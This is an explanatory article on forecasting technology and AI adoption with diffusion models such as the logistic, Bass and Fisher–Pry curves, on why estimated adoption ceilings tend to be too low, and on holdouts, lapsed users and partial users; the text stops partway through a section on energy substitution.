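# Forecasting AI Adoption When Some People Never Switch

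## What an adoption forecast is and where it assumes that everyone switches

An adoption forecast estimates how many people or organisations will use a technology at a future date. Sociologists began studying how new practices spread among farmers in the 1940s, and marketing researchers turned their ideas into equations in the 1960s. Most forecasts still rest on an equation of this kind, called a diffusion model, which describes how use spreads through a population over time. It usually produces an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling is the share of the population that has adopted when growth stops. "Adoption" can mean having ever used the technology, using it in the past two weeks or using it daily, so a forecast needs to state which one it uses.

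Two forecasters can fit the same kind of S-curve to the same two survey results and differ by 25 percentage points on the share of employed Americans who will use AI at work at least a few times a year in 2030. The polling company Gallup first asked about this in 2023, when the share was 21%, according to North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026). By August 2026, Gallup (2026) put it at 53%. If every worker eventually uses AI, the curve through those two points reaches about 89% in 2030. If 35% of workers never do, it reaches about 64%. The data in between barely help to choose between these assumptions. For February 2026, the curve that assumes everyone switches gives 47% and the other gives 49%, while Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports 50%.

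### The logistic curve

Those forecasts come from the logistic curve, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced to describe population growth:

$$A(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

A(t) is the share of the population using the technology at time t, and L is the ceiling on that share. The number k sets the speed of adoption, t₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and e is the constant 2.718. Adoption grows at the rate kA(1 − A/L). Growth therefore depends on how many people already use the technology, since they spread it, and on how far adoption is below the ceiling. It falls to zero as adoption approaches the ceiling.

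The curve can be calculated by hand from the ratio of current users to users still to come, A/(L − A), which grows by the same factor every year on a logistic curve. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio was 21/79, or 0.27, in 2023 and 53/47, or 1.13, in 2026. If the polls are treated as three years apart, the ratio grew 4.24-fold, or 1.62-fold a year. After four more years at that pace, it would be 7.74, and adoption would be 7.74/8.74, or 89%. With a ceiling of 65%, the ratio went from 21/44 to 53/12, which is 2.10-fold growth a year. After four more years, it would be about 86, and adoption would be 65% × 86/87, or 64%.

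The curve with the lower ceiling is also faster, because it has to pass through the same two points with less room above them. Fast early growth is therefore not evidence of a high ceiling.

A forecaster can also estimate L from the data, as *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) did for home solar panels. There were 112,086 installations at the end of May 2024, and the fitted ceiling was 118,600, only 6% higher. The fitted curve flattens at that level, but homeowners may not stop buying panels there. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that estimated ceilings are often close to the last observation.

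### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the other standard equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He wanted to predict when people make their first purchase of a new product. He tested the model on eleven consumer durables and used it for a long-range forecast of colour television sales. It has two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = [p + qF(t)]\,[1 - F(t)], \qquad S(t) = m\,F(t)$$

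F(t) is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is the speed at which F grows. The coefficient p is the chance, in each period, that someone adopts regardless of what others do, for example because of advertising. The coefficient q measures how much that chance rises as others adopt. The sum p + qF is the adoption rate among eventual adopters who have not yet adopted, and 1 − F is the fraction of eventual adopters in that group. S(t) is the number of adopters, and m is the ceiling, here a number of people or purchases. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve, which cannot start unless someone already uses the product.

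*The Bass Model*, a teaching note for marketing students by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, uses a room temperature control unit as its example, with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and m = 16 million units. Nobody owns one at the start, so first-year sales are 0.1 × 16 million = 1.6 million. A tenth of eventual buyers now own the unit, which raises the chance that a remaining buyer buys to 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1 = 0.141. Second-year sales are therefore 0.141 × 14.4 million, or about 2.03 million. The same steps give 2.39 million in the third year, 2.54 million in the fourth and 2.38 million in the fifth, when sales start to fall because fewer buyers remain. After five years, 10.9 million units are in use and F is 0.68.

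That 68% is a share of the people who will ever buy. If the country has 40 million homes and each buyer takes one unit, adoption is 27% of homes after five years and stops at 40%. The equation leaves out the other 24 million homes. F reaches 1 in every Bass forecast, but adoption reaches only m, which the forecaster supplies, so the model does not require that everyone adopt. Lilien and colleagues define this ceiling as the size of the "adopting target segment" and advise setting it from outside evidence, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions, before estimating p and q from sales.

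### Where full switching enters

The simplest way to assume that everyone switches is to set the ceiling, m, equal to the whole population. Forecasters often do this without deciding to, when they drop m from the notation. In *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) correctly define m as the ultimate number of adopters. Elsewhere in the survey, they call F the fraction of adopters "in a population" and write that "almost everyone" eventually adopts the product. A reader who applies the equation for F from that passage to a country's workforce has forecast 100% adoption without giving a reason for it.

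Forecasters who set a lower ceiling have to justify it too. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring how far firms have taken up AI, argues that a single fixed ceiling is too low when new capabilities keep raising it. It replaces the single curve with three, one for each wave of AI capability, whose ceilings add up to the top of a ten-point scale. The argument is fair for AI, whose uses have multiplied since 2023. But the author also chose the three ceilings, so the method still relies on a judgement about how high each curve can go.

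Scaling the data can have the same effect as choosing a ceiling of 100%. A forecaster may divide a series by its expected final value, so that it ends at 100%, or may track the new technology's share of the combined total of old and new, as the Fisher–Pry replacement model does. Both methods are legitimate as long as nobody reads the result as a share of everybody. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), which forecasts job displacement from logistic curves, words this carefully, referring to the point at which 62% of "eventually-adopting organizations" have started to engage with the technology. With k at 0.85 a year, one of the values the paper uses, that point comes about seven months after the middle of the curve. If 62% were instead a share of all organisations, and only 70% of them would ever adopt, the middle would be almost two and a half years in the past and little growth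 would remain.

The adopter types familiar from business books contain the same assumption in another form. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) treated the dates at which people adopt as a bell curve and cut it at one and two standard deviations from the average date. The resulting groups were innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). These percentages add up to 100% of adopters. Rogers wrote that the scheme "is not exhaustive" for innovations that have not reached full use, and that it leaves out non-adopters. People who borrow the categories tend to drop this qualification and assume that the slowest 16% of the population will eventually adopt.

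His own example of a stalled innovation shows the size of the error. In 1983 he put seat belt use in the United States at a plateau of about 20–25%. On the higher figure, the laggards would be 16% of a quarter of the population, or 4%, and the 75% who did not wear belts would have no category at all. (Use rose far above that plateau after states began to require belts, so a long flat stretch does not prove that the ceiling is final.)

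Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, argue that nothing justifies using the same five category sizes for every product, and they derive the sizes from each product's p and q instead. Their categories, like Rogers's, add up to all eventual adopters. They also warn against confusing Rogers's innovators with the "innovators" of the Bass model, who adopt without being influenced by earlier buyers and appear at every stage of the process.

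Simulations have the same problem. In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) sketch an artificial society of 100 agents and divide it among Rogers's five types, with no type for agents that never adopt. In the conventional version of the Bass model that they describe, each year an agent adopts with probability p because of the media, or with probability q times the share of its neighbours who have adopted. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, the values from one of their illustrations, an agent whose neighbours have all adopted has an 84% chance of not adopting in any one year. Only 3% of such agents are still non-adopters after twenty years, and almost none are after fifty, so the rule allows late adoption but not permanent refusal.

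These habits come partly from which technologies researchers have studied. Rogers described a "pro-innovation bias", the implication in most diffusion research that every member of a society should adopt an innovation. He attributed it partly to funding from agencies that promote innovations, and partly to the fact that failed innovations leave much less to study than successful ones. Lilien and colleagues similarly note that when forecasters work by analogy, the past products available for comparison are mostly successes.

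Even with a correct ceiling, a forecast can mislead if it assumes that every adopter switches fully and for good. The Bass model counts first purchases, whose total can only rise. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms taking up AI and tracks active use separately from cumulative ever-adoption, which "cannot decline". Rogers reviewed evidence that adopters stop using innovations often enough to matter. Among Wisconsin farmers, about as many stopped using an innovation in a given year as took it up. In a study of Ohio farmers, 14% of innovators and early adopters later gave up what they had adopted, compared with 40% of laggards. Langrené and colleagues describe extensions of the Bass model that allow for this by subtracting a fixed fraction of current adopters in each period.

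People can adopt an innovation without switching to it completely. Rogers defined adoption as a decision to make "full use" of an innovation, yet his book also describes a new antibiotic spreading among a hundred doctors in Illinois. After about seventeen months, 70% of them were prescribing it, but only 22% were prescribing it exclusively. The rest of the users also kept prescribing two older drugs.

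### Four groups behind one figure

A single adoption figure can obscure the differences between four kinds of people or organisations. Those not yet reached have no access to the technology, have not heard of it or have never seriously considered it. Holdouts could adopt but have not done so for a long time, sometimes after trying the technology and deciding against it. They may or may not adopt later. Lapsed users adopted and then stopped. Partial users have adopted for some purposes and keep the old way for others.

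| Group | In an "ever used" figure | In a "uses it now" figure | Evidence that identifies the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reached | Non-user | Non-user | Access, awareness, whether they have considered it |
| Holdout | Non-user | Non-user | Years of access without adopting, and stated reasons |
| Lapsed user | User | Non-user | Interviews with the same people over time |
| Partial user | User | User | Share of tasks or hours, or what else they still use |

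Gallup's August 2026 figure of 53% counts every employee who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. It combines the 32% of employees who use AI at least a few times a week, including 16% who use it daily, with the 21% who use it less often. Among the 47% who do not use it, the figure does not distinguish a warehouse worker with no access from a lawyer who tried a chatbot in 2024 and gave it up. Even if the total stayed the same next year, individual use could have changed, because new users could offset those who stopped, as they nearly did among the Wisconsin farmers.

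Which group matters depends on the decision. A school district planning to move homework onto AI tools has to distinguish holdouts from families it has not reached, because devices and training may bring in the unreached families, while holdouts will need another way to do the work. A county deciding whether to close an office and answer questions through an AI system could connect residents who lack internet access, but it would still have to serve those who have access and do not want to use the AI system. An employer paying for licences cares more about lapsed and partial users, who are counted as signed up but may do little with the product.

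For economic growth, partial use matters most, because output depends on how much work is done with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, asks its panel to forecast this share. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market built on the same question, forecasts the percentage of US work hours that a study will estimate "as assisted by generative AI". The panel's forecast for 2025 was 4%. In autumn 2025, nearly half of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year.

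## How well adoption models have forecast, and why the final level is hardest

A forecaster who has decided what to count still has to estimate where growth will stop, and early data are little help with that. For example, two technologies could both start at 2% of the population and follow logistic curves with a growth rate k of 0.6 a year, one with a ceiling of 50% and the other with a ceiling of 90%. They would stand at 10.1% and 10.9% after three years, and at 47% and 81% after ten.

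These figures use the same ratio as the Gallup forecasts, current users divided by users still to come. With the 50% ceiling, the ratio starts at 2/48, or 0.042. Three years of growth multiply it by 6.05 (e raised to the power 1.8) to 0.252, so adoption is 50% × 0.252/1.252, or 10.1%. With the 90% ceiling, the ratio starts at 2/88, or 0.023, and rises to 0.138, which gives 10.9%. Over ten years the multiplier is 403, the ratios reach 16.8 and 9.2, and the two forecasts are 34 points apart.

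The ceiling affects growth only through the factor 1 − A/L in the logistic equation, where A is current adoption and L is the ceiling. At 2% adoption that factor is 0.96 with the 50% ceiling and 0.98 with the 90% ceiling, so the two technologies grow almost equally fast. At 10% adoption they gain 4.8 and 5.3 points a year. The difference becomes obvious only at 40%, when they gain 4.8 and 13.3 points a year. A survey of 1,000 people that finds 10% adoption has a margin of error of about ±1.9 points, more than twice the 0.8-point gap between the curves after three years.

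In practice, forecasters also have to estimate k, which makes the problem worse. If the technology with the 50% ceiling grew at 0.633 a year, its curve would stay within about 0.1 percentage points of the 90% curve throughout the first three years.

| Year | Ceiling 50%, k = 0.6 | Ceiling 90%, k = 0.6 | Ceiling 50%, k = 0.633 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
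| 2 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 22.8% | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 7 | 36.8% | 54.2% | 38.9% |
| 10 | 47.2% | 81.1% | 47.9% |

No statistical method could determine from three years of surveys like these whether half the population or nearly everyone will eventually adopt a technology.

### Ceilings that move with the data

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) measured how estimated ceilings change as data are added in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*. They fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations using nonlinear least squares, a standard method that minimizes the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the data, then refitted it with later observations included. On average, for each 10% rise in observed adoption, the estimated ceiling rose by roughly 5%, q fell by 10% and p rose by 15%. If that rate held throughout,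 a doubling of adoption would raise the estimated ceiling by more than 40%.

The estimates may drift because real markets do not follow the Bass model. Van den Bulte and Lilien tested this by simulating adoption data that did follow it, apart from random noise, and the estimates drifted about as much as they had with real data. In conditions like those that marketing forecasters face, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high. The size of the bias depended on the noise, the number of data points and how far the last observation was from the true ceiling.

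A 20% error in the forecast ceiling can greatly distort the estimated share of holdouts. If 80% of workers will eventually adopt a technology, a forecast that is 20% too low would put the ceiling at 64%. It would then count 36% of workers as permanent non-users, when the true figure is 20%.

Adding parameters to the model does not solve this. When Van den Bulte and Lilien tried more flexible models on six innovations, the estimates changed more as data came in. They attribute the instability to too little information in the data for the number of parameters, and a flexible model has more parameters to estimate from the same few points. They also note that estimates can rise for real reasons, such as a growing population.

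Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, tested a generalization of the Bass model that allows for more variety among buyers. Each person has their own propensity to buy, and the forecaster estimates how those propensities are spread across the population. On twelve real data sets, the general model forecast one period ahead more accurately than the Bass model, but its accuracy fell faster at two and three periods ahead. In simulations where the general model was the true one, it was more accurate at all three horizons. A forecaster with real data does not know which model is true, so a good fit and a good forecast for next year are weak reasons to trust a model's estimate of the final adoption level.

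Bemmaor and Lee also found that early estimates of the ceiling can be too high relative to later ones. When adoption was more skewed to the right than a Bass curve, with a longer tail of late adopters, the estimated ceiling fell as they added data. When adoption was skewed to the left, the estimate rose, as in the earlier work.

### Saturation or artefact: home solar in Catalonia

*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* fits a curve to home solar adoption in Catalonia, Spain, with a ceiling of 118,600 systems. That is about 15% above the last count of 102,858 residential systems, which are the ones the curve describes. It is 6% above the total count, which includes 9,228 systems of 10 kilowatts or more that the paper treats as non-residential. The curve could reflect real saturation, or it could be an artefact of a ceiling estimated too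 low.

Catalonia's market is plausibly close to full. Monthly installations peaked and then fell, and the fitted curve's midpoint is the end of January 2023, sixteen months before the data end. Estimates of a ceiling improve once the data extend past the midpoint. If the fit is right, Catalonia has reached 87% of the ceiling.

The estimate of 118,600 may be too low, because something temporary may have slowed installations in 2023. The same paper examines outside influences on the pace of adoption and concludes that public perception, measured by Google searches for electricity prices and for Spain's "solar tax", mattered more than regulation or economic conditions. In its analysis, these influences change the speed of adoption but not the ceiling. The fit that produced the estimate leaves them out, so a drop in public interest would look like a market running out of buyers. The stated standard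 error of 1,200 installations assumes a fixed ceiling and measures only the scatter around the curve, so it would be just as small if the ceiling were wrong. If counts since May 2024 show more than 118,600 residential installations, the estimate was too low.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs to see

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on energy forecasting, measured how much fitted curves underestimate the ceiling at different stages of adoption. For each stage, he ran 10,000 simulations of logistic curves with a known ceiling and fitted a curve to 50 yearly observations from each. When adoption had reached 5% of the true ceiling, the typical estimate was 40% of that ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 20% to 55%. The bias lasted until adoption reached 30–40% of the ceiling. It also appeared with three different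 kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises quickly and approaches its ceiling slowly.

The estimates of k were about right on average, because the early slope is visible in the data, but the estimated midpoint came about three years too early. Forecasts made at 5% therefore tracked the true curve until it reached about 20% of its ceiling, and after that they were too low. Wagenvoort offers this as a statistical explanation for Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

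These results used a fitting method matched to the noise in the simulated data. With ordinary nonlinear least squares, the typical estimate was 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of estimates ranged from 20% of the true ceiling to 20 times it. When forecasting a share of a population, a forecaster can rule out ceilings above 100%. This removes the impossibly high estimates but keeps the low ones, so forecasts of shares are especially likely to be too low.

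Gallup's figure of 53% for AI use at work is past the 30–40% threshold whatever the ceiling is, because the ceiling cannot exceed 100%. Passing it is only limited reassurance, since Gallup's series starts in 2023 and the simulated forecaster had 50 years of data. Daily use at work is 16% and could still be early in its adoption curve.

Wagenvoort also proposes a correction, which works in four steps:

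1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data and note the ceiling, the growth rate and the amount of noise.
2. Simulate many artificial series with the same growth rate and noise but a known ceiling, and cut them off at different stages.
3. Fit a curve to each artificial series, and calculate how far the estimated ceiling falls short of the known one at each stage.
4. Find the stage that best matches the real series and divide the original estimate by the average shortfall there. If the estimated ceiling is 20% and estimates at that stage average 40% of the truth, the corrected ceiling is 50%.

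In simulations where adoption had reached 5% of its ceiling, the corrected estimate was right on average, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 60% and 125% of the true value. The method depends on reliable estimates of growth and noise, and it began to fail when Wagenvoort doubled the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 on his scale.

The data in his own applications are noisier than that. With the correction, he estimates that electric vehicles will rise from about 20% of new car sales worldwide in 2024 to about 70% in 2030. That estimate rests on 15 observations with noise of about 0.42, and the solar series he also corrects has noise of 0.52. He presents both as illustrations, and they are well outside the conditions in which the method worked. Most AI adoption series are even shorter than the electric vehicle series, so a forecaster cannot simply apply the correction to them, but can use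 the direction of the bias as a reason to widen the forecast range upwards.

### Backtests on 120 technologies

Simulations assume that adoption follows a known curve. Wagenvoort's fourth chapter, written with François Lafond, Joel Dyer and J. Doyne Farmer, moves to real data on 120 technologies, from canals and monasteries to mobile phones. When he divided each series by its own ceiling and adjusted for its speed and starting date, the curves nearly coincided. A single equation accounted for 93% of the variation:

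$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY\left[1 - \left(\frac{Y}{L}\right)^{2/3}\right]$$

Here Y is the level of use. With an exponent of 1, this would be the logistic curve. The exponent of 2/3 makes growth peak at about 46% of the ceiling and gives the curve a longer tail. The best exponent ranged from 0.35 to 1.28 depending on the test, and he chose 2/3 as a compromise. The common shape does not help forecast the final level, because the curves coincide only after the researcher divides each one by its ceiling, which he must already know.

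A backtest is a forecast made with only the data available at a past date, then compared with what happened. Wagenvoort forecast each technology's later use from the data up to the point where use reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its final level. Only 68 technologies had enough early data for a forecast at 5%.

| Forecast made at | Typical error, 2/3 curve | Typical error, logistic curve | Lean of the 2/3 curve |
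|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of final level | 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold | 7% too low |
| 10% | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold | 7% too high |
| 25% | 1.8-fold | 1.9-fold | 12% too high |
| 50% | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 35% too high |

A 2.5-fold error means the forecast was 2.5 times too high or too low. The thesis describes errors from the 5% point as typically within a factor of two, but the errors it lists for levels at or above a quarter of the ceiling correspond to factors of 2.4 to 2.8.

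A forecast with a typical 2.5-fold error is still useful when adoption grows twentyfold, as it does from 5% of its ceiling to the ceiling. It is much less useful for estimating how many people will never adopt. If a forecast puts the final level at 30% of the population, a 2.5-fold error either way gives a range of 12% to 75%, and half of the forecasts had larger errors than that.

The forecasts in the last column lean the opposite way from the usual bias because of the method. These are Bayesian forecasts, which start from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, and update it with the data. Wagenvoort's prior for the ceiling peaks at 36 times the current level of use. When use is at 5% of the ceiling, the true multiple is 20, so the prior roughly fits. When use is at 50%, the true multiple is 2, and the prior probably pulls the forecast up. The method avoids low ceilings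 mainly by assuming that a lot of growth remains, since the early data cannot show how much remains. Wagenvoort also tested priors that depend on how far along the curve a technology appears to be, and these made forecasts from the 5% point considerably more accurate. Accurate outside knowledge about the ceiling is therefore very useful.

Wagenvoort also tested calibration, or how well stated probabilities match outcomes. Well-calibrated 90% ranges contain the result about 90% of the time. His first forecasts were overconfident, with too many technologies ending up above the stated range. The largest gap between a stated probability and the actual frequency was about 30 percentage points, at the 5% point. Widening the ranges, more on the upper side than the lower, cut the largest gap to 14 points. He refitted the widening 120 times, leaving out one technology each time, and got almost the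 same result. A 14-point gap is still large for someone planning around a 90% range.

The Bass model did much worse than the 2/3 curve in the same test. Its forecasts were strongly biased downwards and poorly calibrated. Wagenvoort did not adjust the prior to suit the Bass model, so he draws no firm conclusion about it in general.

Solar power is still growing almost exponentially, so its eventual level is very uncertain. One estimate puts solar between 0.3% and 14% of the way to that level, with a median of 2.2%. No choice of growth curve can narrow this range much until growth starts to slow.

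### What the 120 technologies leave out

Wagenvoort started with 1,362 series covering 339 technologies. The filters he applied matter to anyone who wants to use the results to forecast a technology that might stall:

- He cut off each series where a sustained decline began. This removed about 6,400 of 56,000 data points.
- He dropped 404 series with fewer than ten data points.
- He dropped 290 series that had not passed 80% of their estimated ceiling, and 211 with too few observations from the early part of the curve.
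- He kept one series per technology, which removed 302.
- He dropped 34 more for unclear saturation, erratic data or similar problems, and one because it closely tracked another.

The 80% rule refers to each technology's own fitted ceiling, so a product that stalled at a quarter of households could pass with a ceiling of about a quarter. The set includes nuclear electricity, which levelled off at about 4.5% of the world's useful energy. Only 42 of the 120 series are shares. The rest are quantities, such as tonnes of cement or miles of railway, which have no population to be a share of. The thesis therefore gives no evidence on whether technologies usually reach everyone or stop short.

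The filters also make the backtests easier than real forecasting. Wagenvoort starts each forecast before the technology passes 50% of its final level, so every technology still had substantial growth ahead of it. A forecaster today does not know whether AI use is at 50% of its ceiling or 95%. None of these backtests covers a technology that was about to stop growing, which is when a prior that assumes a lot of remaining growth causes the largest errors.

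He repeated the analysis with 154 technologies, restoring series that he had removed partly on judgement, and the results were similar. But those series had already passed the 80% rule, so the check does not address this problem. He acknowledges that his results apply only to technologies that completed an S-curve, and that his sources favour successful ones.

Using data up to 1974, the method gave a median forecast of about 11,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear power for 2024, more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500. The outcome was still inside the 95% range, near the bottom. By 1984, after the accident at Three Mile Island had slowed construction, the same method forecast the later trend reasonably well. The slowdown of the early 1980s lasted, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss it as noise.

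The data for telegraphs and sailing ships end near their peak, before their use declined, so both count as completed successes. The backtests do not measure whether a technology keeps its users after it reaches its ceiling, so they provide no evidence about lapsed users.

### Forecasting how the old technology declines

A forecast of how many people switch to a new technology also implies how many stay with the old one. MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, a marketing thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, tested whether growth models can forecast the old technology's decline. He compared the logistic, Gompertz, Bass and log-logistic curves on 25 series in which a new technology was displacing an older one. He also built a forecast by averaging all 25 series after putting them on a common scale, and asked an online panel of 250 British managers with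 forecasting experience to continue 12 of the series by judgement.

The Bass and logistic models were consistently the best of the four, and the average of the 25 series did about as well. Over short horizons, the simplest method, a straight line through the last three data points, matched or beat all of these.

For the 12 series that the managers saw, MacRae scored each method against a benchmark of no further change, so a score of 1 is no better than the benchmark and lower scores are better. One period ahead, the straight line scored 0.42, the Bass model 0.45, the logistic model 0.46 and the managers 0.47. Over four periods, the managers scored 0.30, the logistic model 0.34, the Bass model 0.37 and the straight line 0.39. The managers with these scores saw the data as a table of numbers. Those who saw a graph scored 0.75 one period ahead, although they had caught up with the Bass model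 by the fourth period.

The straight line did well because S-curves are nearly straight in the middle, where these declines were steepest. But a straight line has no lower limit, so it eventually predicts a negative number of users for the old technology. Accuracy over a year or two is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right final level.

The direction of the errors also matters for holdouts. On these 12 series, the logistic model underestimated the old technology's market share by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the Gompertz model underestimated it by 7 to 12 points. The Bass model was nearly unbiased, and the log-logistic model overestimated the share by 4 to 7 points. Errors on individual series varied by about 10 points, so with 12 series this is only a hint that the usual curves make old technologies disappear too fast.

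MacRae's selection rules probably make that hint weaker than it should be. He required that the old technology once had at least 70% of its market, and that the data extended past the point where it had lost half. An old technology that lost a third of its users and then held steady would not qualify. His 25 series therefore include no cases in which the old technology kept most of its users, so they can't be used to estimate how common those cases are.

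### Using more than the curve

Forecasters choosing a curve usually refer to Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who specialise in diffusion models. Their 2006 paper, *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation*, reviewed 25 years of work on the subject. Wagenvoort cites their comparison of 22 S-curve equations, which found that whether a curve is symmetric matters more than which equation produces it. MacRae cites their warning that straight lines can compete only in the short term because they never level off. These findings help with the shape of the curve but don't show where adoption will level off, so some researchers have turned to information about the people and products involved.

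Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, modelled individual households in Austin, Texas. Each quarter, a household without solar panels compares the value of installing now with the value of waiting. The comparison depends on costs, rebates, expected electricity savings and how many neighbours within a given distance already have panels. Households also differ in wealth, location and attitude, so some are much less likely to install than others. The model forecast installations more accurately than a Bass model on data not used to fit it. The researchers also used out-of-sample accuracy to choose between versions of their own model, which may overstate its advantage over the Bass model.

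In their simulations, households hurry to install before a rebate ends, bringing forward later purchases, and installations drop when it expires. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to total installations would take the drop as a sign that the market is nearly full, whereas in the household model it comes from the change in price. The same could happen with AI if a free trial or a subsidised price ended.

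A household model needs a history of adoption. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) tried to predict ownership without one in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*. In 2022 they surveyed 678 American adults about 65 consumer technologies, asking which ones their household owned and how they rated the ones they knew on qualities such as usefulness, enjoyment and ease of use. They then predicted ownership of each technology from its ratings and age, using a model fitted to the other 64.

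A model that used only the years since launch was wrong by 14.4 percentage points on average. Adding the human ratings reduced the error to 12.0 points. Using language model ratings instead reduced it to 7.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.5 points with GPT-5.5.

The better results with AI ratings are hard to interpret because the researchers collected those ratings in 2026. By then, the language models' training data included years of commentary on which of these products had succeeded, so a language model may rate a product as useful partly because it succeeded. For a product that has not launched, the 12-point error with human ratings is a safer guide to the method's accuracy. That error is about as large as many of the differences between rival forecasts.

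Vartanova and colleagues repeated the ownership survey in 2025 and tried to use the ratings to predict the change since 2022. The ratings did no better than assuming no change, but ownership had changed little in those three years, so there was not much to predict. The ratings do predict the level of ownership on the survey date, which is the final level only for products that have finished spreading.

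### What an early slowdown is worth as evidence

The most common measured error in this literature is setting the ceiling, or final level of adoption, too low. A forecast that some people will never use AI depends on a low ceiling, but the standard methods tend to produce one whether or not it is real. An early slowdown in adoption therefore doesn't prove that some people will never switch.

Suppose that AI use at work reaches 58% of American employees next year, growth slows, and a curve fitted to the data gives a ceiling of 60%. If that estimate were 20% too low, as Van den Bulte and Lilien found it could be, the true ceiling would be 75%. More than a third of the 40% who looked like permanent non-users would then adopt later.

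Overall adoption can also slow because it combines groups that move at different speeds. Wagenvoort shows that averaging many logistic curves with different speeds and dates produces a curve that slows early and has a long tail, even though none of the separate curves does. A national figure for AI use combines software firms that adopted in 2023 with restaurants that may start in 2030, so its growth can slow once the software firms have finished adopting, long before the restaurants reach their ceiling. The groups can also have different ceilings, as the economist Zvi Griliches found in the 1950s for hybrid corn across American regions.

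100% is still not a safe default, because a forecaster who raises every estimated ceiling will be wrong about the technologies that do stall. Estimates from early data tend to be too low, but this bias shrinks as more of the curve becomes visible. Nuclear power's slowdown was real, the estimates for right-skewed products started too high, and the backtests include no technology whose adoption was about to stop.

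A simple check follows from Van den Bulte and Lilien's results. The forecaster fits the curve to the data up to each past year in turn and compares the estimated ceilings. If they rise along with adoption, from 50% to 55% to 60%, the estimate is following the data and the slowdown is weak evidence of a real ceiling. If they stay near 60% while adoption rises from 45% to 55%, the slowdown is stronger evidence. Most measures of AI use have only a few surveys behind them, too few for this check to settle the question, so the case for holdouts has to rest on evidence about the non-users themselves.

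## Old technologies that stayed in use

The records of older technologies, unlike those of AI, are long enough to show whether people who are slow to switch eventually do. Tractors took about fifty years to outnumber horses on American farms and then replaced them almost completely, while most Americans who read books still read printed ones. Records like these can help a forecaster judge when an old way of doing things is likely to survive, and they show where the standard model of replacement fails.

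### The Fisher–Pry model

The model comes from two researchers at General Electric. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, considered a new product competing with an old one for the same job. If f is the new product's share of their combined total, the old product's share is 1 − f. The model has one equation, which can take either of these forms:

$$\frac{1}{f}\frac{df}{dt} = k(1-f) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{f}{1-f} = e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

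This is the logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100%, so the forecaster estimates only the speed k and the midpoint t₀. On the left, the growth rate of the new product's share is proportional to the old product's remaining share. The ratio on the right is the one from the Gallup forecasts.

Suppose a new product has 5% of a market and its share follows a logistic curve with a growth rate, k, of 0.2 a year. The product has 51% of the market after fifteen years, 95.5% after thirty and 99.8% after forty-five, when the old product is almost gone.

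Fisher and Pry assume that once a new product has a few percent of the market, it always goes on to replace the old one completely. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) summarises this as a substitution that "will proceed to completion along a logistic substitution curve".

*Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024) reports Fisher and Pry's warning that a substitution may stop short because some segments of the market are "locked". A forecaster can allow for this by lowering the ceiling on the new product's market share. If 30% of the market in the example never switches, the new product has 68% after thirty years instead of 95.5%.

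### Fuels that did not disappear

The best-known application of the model is to the world's energy supply. In *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975), the physicist Cesare Marchetti hypothesized that fuels compete for a market "like different brands of soap". He tested this by projecting the 1930s trend in oil's share of American energy to 1970, and reported that the results were within 1% of the real figures.

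Energy usually has more than two competitors, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic extended the model. In their version each fuel goes through three phases:

1. Growth, in which its share rises along a logistic curve.
2. Saturation, in which it is the oldest fuel still gaining share. Its share is whatever the other fuels leave, so it slows, peaks and starts to fall.
3. Decline, in which its share falls along a logistic curve towards zero. Newer fuels do not affect how fast it falls.

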